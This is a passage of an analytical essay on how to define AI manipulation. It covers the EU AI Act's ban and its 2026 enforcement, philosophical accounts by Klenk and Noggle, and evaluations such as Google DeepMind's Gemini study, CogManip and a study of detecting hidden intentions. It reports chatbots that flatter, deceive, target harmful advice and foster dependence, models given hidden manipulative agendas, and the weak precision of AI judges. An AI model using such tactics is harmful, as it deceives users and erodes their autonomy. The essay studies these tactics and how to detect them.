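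This distinction resembles the pursuit condition, and it has the same trouble with rare behaviour. The harmful advice from Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot could seem incidental if judged by how few conversations contained it, but the chatbot had learned which 2% of users to give it to. The guidelines would allow an authority to take this targeting into account. An authority normally considers the average member of the group that a system affects, but for personalised manipulation it may look at the effect on particular individuals.

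### Impaired decisions and significant harm

According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. Hardly anyone who uses a tutor or a feed knows the last of these, so the dilemma about covertness returns. The word "appreciably" keeps the ban from covering everything by limiting it to a substantial loss of the ability to choose, but the guidelines do not specify how much loss is substantial. They also leave open what people would "otherwise" have decided, which depends on the choice of baseline.

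The influence doesn't always have to be covert, because the Act's preamble extends the ban to cases where people are aware of an influence but can't control or resist it. This could include a user whom the companion app guilt-trips, or a teenager who watches until three in the morning while annoyed with herself.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines recommend judging whether it is significant by how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it adds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify, while encouraging suicide or violent crime clearly does. Cases in between need individual assessment.

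The threshold limits what the law bans, not what counts as manipulation. For example, a company might train its staff by sending them fake phishing emails that exploit their biases. The guidelines describe these techniques as manipulative but permit them because they do no significant harm. The smoker's chatbot would probably also count as manipulative but be permitted. Separating the ban from the definition avoids wrongly implying that a lie told for someone's own good can't be manipulative. But since harm is no longer part of the concept, something else has to explain what makes a technique manipulative.

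### Lawful persuasion

The guidelines try to explain this by contrasting manipulation with lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about what the system is for, gives accurate information and helps people judge it for themselves. Manipulation mostly works covertly, often exploits psychological weaknesses, and tends to benefit the manipulator at the person's expense. Consent can also matter. In the European Commission's example, a language tutor may use subliminal techniques if it operates transparently and its users freely agree to them.

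The guidelines also treat compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, as a sign that a practice is persuasion. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, adds that advertising and other common commercial practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they are lawful. An authority can check some of this compliance, such as whether a company obtained consent, without deciding whether anyone was manipulated. But a practice can comply with data protection law and still wear down a teenager's resolve.

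On this reading, most of the eight cases come out sensibly:

- The exercise tutor and the habit coach are lawful if their users know what they are agreeing to.
- The health campaign is persuasion as long as it is accurate and open about its aims.
- The clickbait feed wastes a few minutes at a time, which is probably too little harm.
- The flattering chatbot could fall under the ban, because a user lost her savings and the law doesn't depend on how the developers trained it.
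- The accidental wrong answer usually falls outside the ban if the provider warned users about errors, built in safeguards and didn't offer the system for sensitive uses such as health or education.

The therapy chatbot and the companion app are harder to judge. The guidelines permit a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary stress. That reasoning is easy to accept for smoking but much harder to accept for the patient who stopped speaking to his parents, because nobody can tell from a medical chart whether that was a benefit.

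The guidelines give two examples of companion apps. One uses human-like features to make people more engaged, which is acceptable if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment". The other uses such features to make people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicide, and may be banned. Both could have the same design and the same training on return visits. To tell them apart before anyone is seriously harmed, an authority has to decide when an attachment becomes unhealthy.

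### Enforcement in 2026

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to identify themselves as automated. This makes systems less covert in one respect, but it doesn't tell people what a system is trying to change. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that responsibility for the bans is split between the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, depending on the system and where it operates.

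As of early October 2026, no authority seems to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(a), and the guidance on manipulation doesn't seem to have changed this year. It is therefore still unclear how strictly authorities will apply the ban. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will outnumber large fines in the first year.

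Legislators amended the list of bans in Article 5, which from 2 December 2026 also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the new rules by offering a system for this purpose, or by offering one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without adequate safeguards. Although judging whether safeguards are adequate takes some discretion, an inspector can recognise the forbidden output by looking at the image and, where consent matters, asking whether the person gave it. No comparable inspection shows that a conversation was manipulative.

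### What regulators and courts have to decide

Parts of Article 5(1)(a) do exclude some cases. An investigator can identify an image too brief to notice in a video, a false claim by a chatbot, or the clearest kinds of harm without first deciding whether there was manipulation.

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" does require one. The guidelines define it as undermining people's autonomy, material distortion as influence that goes beyond lawful persuasion, and persuasion as influence that respects autonomy. These definitions don't help a reader determine whether a feed respects its users' autonomy. The same problem affects a neighbouring ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of children and other groups, which fits the fourteen-year-old's feed better. There the guidelines contrast addictive design with "legitimate" efforts to keep users engaged, but an authority would need help telling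 the two apart.

The law therefore leaves the hardest judgement to regulators and courts, which isn't necessarily a defect. Courts have long judged reasonable care without a formula, and their decisions have become fairly predictable because they give reasons and compare new cases with old ones. A company that disagrees with a decision about its companion app can challenge those reasons, which it couldn't do if the answer were an unstated assumption in the definition.

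Authorities can also obtain facts that outsiders lack. The AI Office can demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a new tool also lets engineers and other insiders submit information anonymously. An engineer might reveal, for example, that a company knew its reward favoured late-night use by teenagers and released the feed anyway. The law doesn't require such an incentive, and its presence wouldn't prove manipulation, but it would help show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which matters under the guidelines.

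The ban also doesn't need to cover every manipulative system. Suppose that only 15 of the regulator's 60 clearly harmful systems do significant harm, and that 13 of these are manipulative. About 87% of the systems the ban covers would then be manipulative, but it would miss 37 of the 50 manipulative systems. A definition of manipulation that missed so many would be very poor, but the ban may still be reasonable, because consumer law also covers misleading and aggressive business practices and, as the European Commission points out, doesn't require significant harm.

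Leaving the judgement to authorities has drawbacks, though. Companies can't be sure in advance where the limits are, and national authorities may draw them differently. The judgement will also be contentious when the influence concerns politics or religion, because the people judging have their own views.

This arrangement helps AI safety researchers less than it helps regulators. The researchers wanted a test that developers could apply during training, before anyone was harmed. Developers can't calculate at that stage whether a court would find that a chatbot had appreciably impaired someone's decision. A ruling on one companion app might come years after its release, and it would help mainly with similar systems.

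## Defining manipulation by how the influence works

Developers can't wait for a court's ruling, but they can read a chatbot's replies during training, so a condition on the means of influence might suit them better. It might also cover cases that other conditions wrongly exclude. The chatbot that used an invented statistic to frighten a smoker into quitting left him better off, and Janice's father hid nothing from her when he guilt-tripped her, but both used objectionable means to change someone's mind. The tutor shouldn't count as manipulative, because it changes its students by explaining things to them.

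### Bypassed and impaired reasoning

The best-known condition of this kind is that manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning. Philosophers define "bypass" in several ways. Klenk uses the common definition, that an influence bypasses reasoning if it works without conscious deliberation. For example, someone who has a chatbot write a guilt-tripping appeal for a charity is appealing to readers' emotions rather than their judgement of the charity.

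Klenk argues that this condition covers too much. People accept most of what they hear without deliberating about it. If a tutor that has been reliable for months says that the square root of two can't be written as a fraction, a student will usually just believe it. She trusts the tutor and doesn't consciously weigh any evidence, so the influence bypasses her reasoning, but nobody would call it manipulation. Ordinary mental shortcuts raise the same problem. Someone who has to guess which of two foreign cities is larger may pick the one she has heard of, which is sensible if famous cities tend to be larger. A quiz that prompts this shortcut isn't manipulating her. Klenk adds that the condition covers too little, because manipulation through peer pressure or charm doesn't seem to bypass reasoning. A boy who starts smoking to keep his friends may have thought about it carefully.

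A natural repair is to define manipulation as influence that makes a person reason worse than she otherwise would. This excludes trusting a reliable source and using a sound shortcut, since both tend to produce true beliefs, but it includes the smoker's invented statistic. Applying the definition requires a standard of good reasoning, but people who disagree about which influence is legitimate can still agree that a made-up number is bad evidence. So where the concern is false or badly supported beliefs, the definition does separate manipulation from other influence.

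The condition works less well for feelings and habits. The fourteen-year-old who knows she should stop watching the feed can still reason well, so the condition must also cover weakened self-control to count the feed as manipulative. Whether a therapy chatbot's breathing exercise improves or impairs a patient's state of mind depends on whether her fear was warranted.

The philosopher Robert Noggle has defended a fuller account of such standards, on which a manipulator intends to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. Klenk objects to the requirement of intention. Web-design software can show visitors different versions of a page and automatically keep whichever sells most. The winning version may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, even though the site's owner only wanted sales and never meant to trick anyone. A recommender trained on clicks can produce a similar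 result without anyone intending it.

### Indifference to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a goal, but where the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain why the influencer chose those means over others. The goal need not be anyone's intention. For example, a page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designer intended. The definition does exclude accidental influence, such as the intimidating effect a very tall person may have on others.

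An honest persuader chooses her words to show people why they should believe or do something, while a manipulator uses whatever works best, which is sometimes a good argument. Klenk takes an example from Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks that is the most promising way to win. On Klenk's view she is manipulating the voters, because she cares only whether her tactics are effective.

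This account handles several cases where the other conditions failed, including Janice's father, the smoker's chatbot, and the flattering chatbot trained against a frozen reward model. It covers the last case because revealing reasons was not why training favoured the chatbot's praise.

### The account applied to engagement training

A feed trained on viewing time picks each video for its effect on viewing time, regardless of whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. Klenk uses YouTube's "watch next" recommendations to illustrate this indifference. The system selects extremist videos this way, but it selects recipes and lectures on vaccines the same way. Klenk accepts that his account therefore counts every recommendation the system makes as manipulative, including those that suit the viewer perfectly.

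The tutor trained on thumbs-up ratings is like Gorin's politician, because it explains only when explaining earns more approval than the easy repeat. Its reward isn't based on whether an explanation reveals reasons, so Klenk's account counts it as manipulative even when it correctly explains fractions. The overgeneration objection therefore applies to this account too, and in one respect the account does worse than the incentive test. The incentive test excludes a recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original preferences, but Klenk's account counts it as manipulative because a predicted click isn't a reason.

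Klenk warns in his paper on generative AI that such systems may "come away as necessarily manipulative", which would blur the boundary he thinks plausibly exists between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He still lists this as a key challenge in his later summary of the view. In the earlier paper, he treated chatbots that optimise for influence on their users as a possible future development, because he took systems like ChatGPT to be predicting text. The problem is no longer hypothetical; developers were already using approval training by then, and Meta has since trained a chatbot on its users' heart emojis.

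### Ways to narrow the account

Klenk tentatively suggests asking what a system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this user in this situation. If that differs from what the system actually produced, the difference is a sign of indifference. The tutor does well on this test because a system built to reveal reasons would also have explained the method. The feed does badly, at least at one in the morning, because a system built to reveal reasons would have given the teenager a reason to stop.

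But this comparison counts the tutor as non-manipulative only because it departs from the definition. Gorin's politician says exactly what a sincere politician would say, and Klenk still thinks she is manipulative. So a difference in output may be evidence of indifference, but the lack of one doesn't show that a system cares about reasons. The comparison also requires a description of the output that would reveal reasons, and Klenk acknowledges that this ideal needs more detail. The ideal is fairly clear for a lesson on fractions but much less so for a song or a word of comfort.

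One could instead ask how an output earned its reward. In the tutor example, explanations raise ratings only because students come to understand the method, so reasons help explain why training favoured them. In the app with identical numbers, finished answers raise ratings because students come to depend on the app, so this question distinguishes it from the tutor. Developers could check this by testing whether students who rate an answer highly can justify it themselves.

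This is probably the best reply for a defender of Klenk's account, but it gives up part of the account. The politician no longer counts as a manipulator, since her arguments win votes by giving voters reasons. The reply still has trouble with good influence that doesn't work through reasons. The habit coach times its reminders for when its user gives in most easily, but she hired it and would presumably object to calling this manipulation.

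Developers could also reward a system partly for giving good reasons. Klenk's criterion is whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of means. Suppose flattery earns the tutor 0.70 of a thumbs-up, and its developers add a bonus of 0.20 for accurate explanations, raising the reward for explaining from 0.60 to 0.80. Explaining then earns more than flattery only because of the bonus, so the bonus is decisive. But if the only alternative is the easy repeat, explaining earns more even without the bonus, so the bonus isn't decisive. Taken literally, the criterion would count the same tutor as manipulative when the alternative is the easy repeat, but not when it is flattery. One could avoid this by counting the bonus as decisive if it would change enough other choices, but would then have to say how many are enough.

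Finally, Klenk leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong. He suggests that people might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics, and that the benefits of a public health campaign might outweigh its manipulative character. The habit coach could then be manipulative but acceptable. This makes a broad definition easier to defend, but developers then need a separate account of which manipulation is acceptable.

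### Google DeepMind's study of tactics

Researchers who evaluate models need something they can count, and several recent evaluations count the tactics a model uses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by a team at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and lets the person reflect on them. On this definition, the process of manipulation always does some harm, even if the outcome is good, so the smoker's chatbot is manipulative.

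The team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India). Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For roughly half of these people, the team also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the others it listed no tactics and told the model not to deceive. Participants then stated their position again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment for a cause they supported.

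Propensity (how often the tactics appear) and efficacy (whether people change) did not reliably go together. The team measured propensity only in the policy conversations, using a language model to judge whether replies contained any of eight tactics. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for tactics, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Among participants who started on the opposite side, about 49% switched sides when the instructions asked for tactics and 46% when they didn't, not a significant difference. About 31% of those who read the cards switched.

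The pattern varied by subject. In finance, the model with instructions to use tactics was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at making them switch. In health, it made more people switch. The model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views about health supplements. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two.

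People tended to move less towards the model's position in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons it made.

A high efficacy score can't show that a model manipulated anyone, because efficacy covers any change towards the model's position, including change produced by an excellent honest case. This is why the team calls the measure "persuasive efficacy". Separating manipulation from honest persuasion depends entirely on the propensity measure, which in turn depends on the choice of tactics.

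### CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 manipulation tactics into three groups. Six tactics, such as fabrication and false claims of authority, distort information or the user's understanding of it. Five, such as flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, work on emotions. The other four conceal the model's strategy, for example by feigning neutrality. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic questions, consumer advice and life planning.

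In each scenario, GPT-4o played the user for four turns with each of 13 models. Another version of GPT-4o then scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged over 30, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was among those nine, although only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above it in general ability. The most common tactics were flattery to gain trust, pretending to share the user's goals and feigned neutrality. No model flatly denied facts the user had stated or kept defending an error the user had pointed out.

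The judge also rated each simulated user's resistance, meaning how well the user kept an independent view. Average resistance fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to low resistance. But the judge gave both ratings in a single pass, so part of the correlation may come from its overall assessment of each conversation.

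The scores don't show how models behave without a motive to manipulate. Under the standard instructions, the model was a "dialogue-guiding AI" with a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. It also wrote private reasoning, which the judge could read. The judge had to give points for even an extra sentence of empathy or "a seemingly neutral suggestion" if the model had planned it for a purpose, and was told not to give a zero lightly.

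These rules would count a good tutor as manipulative. If the tutor privately noted that a student was nervous and then encouraged her so that she would try the exercise, the judge could give it points for flattery. Some evidence suggests that the benchmark overgenerates in this way. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its score for feigned neutrality rose. They suspect that the model was only wording things more cautiously.

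### Rare manipulation and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models can detect hidden intentions, their term for covert agendas that steer what users believe or do. Their ten categories include emotional manipulation, covert advertising, political slant, false claims of consensus and vague answers that avoid commitment. They set up two small models to show these behaviours when triggered and collected answers to 4,000 prompts. Half of the answers contained a hidden intention, and the researchers knew which ones.

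When GPT-4.1 had a description of the category to look for, it missed 12% of the hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean answers. With equal numbers of each, about 90% of its alarms would be right. This share is called precision, and it depends on how common manipulation is. If π is the proportion of conversations that are manipulative, t the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags, then

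precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 conversations are manipulative. GPT-4.1 catches 88 of them, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 clean conversations, or 10%. Only 88 of its 1,078 flags are correct, or about 8%. If only ten of the 10,000 conversations were manipulative, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

An auditor usually doesn't know which kind of manipulation to look for. The table applies the average error rates that Srivastav and colleagues report to the same 10,000 conversations.

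| Judge | Knows the category? | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 88 | 990 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 80 | 1,881 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 73 | 990 | 7% |
| o3 | No | 48 | 297 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 98 | 6,534 | 1.5% |

The judges with fewer false alarms generally miss more. OpenAI's o3 has the best precision in the table but misses over half of the manipulative conversations, while Claude Opus 4 catches nearly all of them but also flags two thirds of the clean ones. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten descriptions at once reduced its misses to 9% but raised its false-alarm rate to 29%. Newer judges may do better, though GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative conversations. If 1% of conversations are manipulative, a judge that catches 88% of them could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of clean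 conversations for half its alarms to be right.

Some of these false alarms may be correct, because Srivastav and colleagues planted one category of manipulation in each manipulative answer and a judge looking for any kind could have noticed another. But the planted behaviour was obvious and confined to a single answer, so real cases are probably harder to detect.

An auditor assessing a whole system doesn't have to be right about each conversation. With the error rates in the first row, the judge would flag 10% of conversations from a system that never manipulates and 10.8% from one that manipulates in 1% of its conversations. In a sample of 10,000, that difference is large enough to notice if the false-alarm rate is known exactly. But the false-alarm rate may not be the same for every system. If the judge wrongly flags slightly more conversations about health than about cooking, an honest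 health chatbot could look worse than a manipulative cooking assistant.

Counting false alarms requires knowing which conversations are free of manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues knew because they had planted the manipulative behaviour themselves. They acknowledge that what manipulation-free behaviour would look like in deployed systems is an open question, because the line between helpful persuasion and covert manipulation depends on the user, the subject and the earlier conversation.

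### What belongs on a list of tactics

With a list of tactics, two people can code the same reply and measure how much they disagree. In Google DeepMind's study, the language model that served as judge agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human coders only 57% of the time. For a small sample of these replies, agreement between the experts and the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between the experts and lay coders it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. In CogManip, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.46, even after Yue and colleagues adjusted for how strict each person was. They take this as support for the judge, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

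One reason for disagreement is that the words alone may not show whether a remark is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He doubts that anyone can reliably tell which without knowing why the speaker said it.

The definitions of the tactics also differ in how much judgement they require. A coder can check some of the eight tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* against the facts. A false promise offers a reward that the model cannot deliver, and an appeal to fear exaggerates or invents a danger. The coder can apply these definitions without first deciding whether the model is being manipulative. But the definition of maligning a group includes blaming it "unfairly", so the coder has to decide what would be fair.

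Other definitions lack this qualification and cover too much if a coder applies them literally. One tactic is to make the user doubt her own perception by questioning her perspective, capabilities or memory. A tutor does this whenever it tells a student that she has misread the question. Another is to make someone feel he has done wrong, which a chatbot might do by truthfully telling a man that he endangered his children by driving drunk. Coders presumably leave such cases out, but they do so by relying on their own sense of which influence is legitimate.

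The same lists don't cover the app that makes students dependent, because each finished answer it gives is accurate and the student asked for it. CogManip includes encouraging dependence, but defines it as drawing out the conversation or implying that the user can rely only on the AI, and the app may do neither. Similarly, each video in the teenager's feed may be harmless, while hundreds of them weaken her resolve. A coder who looks for tactics one reply or one video at a time would find nothing to record.

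Google DeepMind's team chose its eight tactics after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Critics can challenge such a list one tactic at a time, which is easier than arguing over whether a whole system is "exploitative". But to decide whether appeals to guilt belong on the list, the experts need a view about when it is legitimate to make someone feel guilty.
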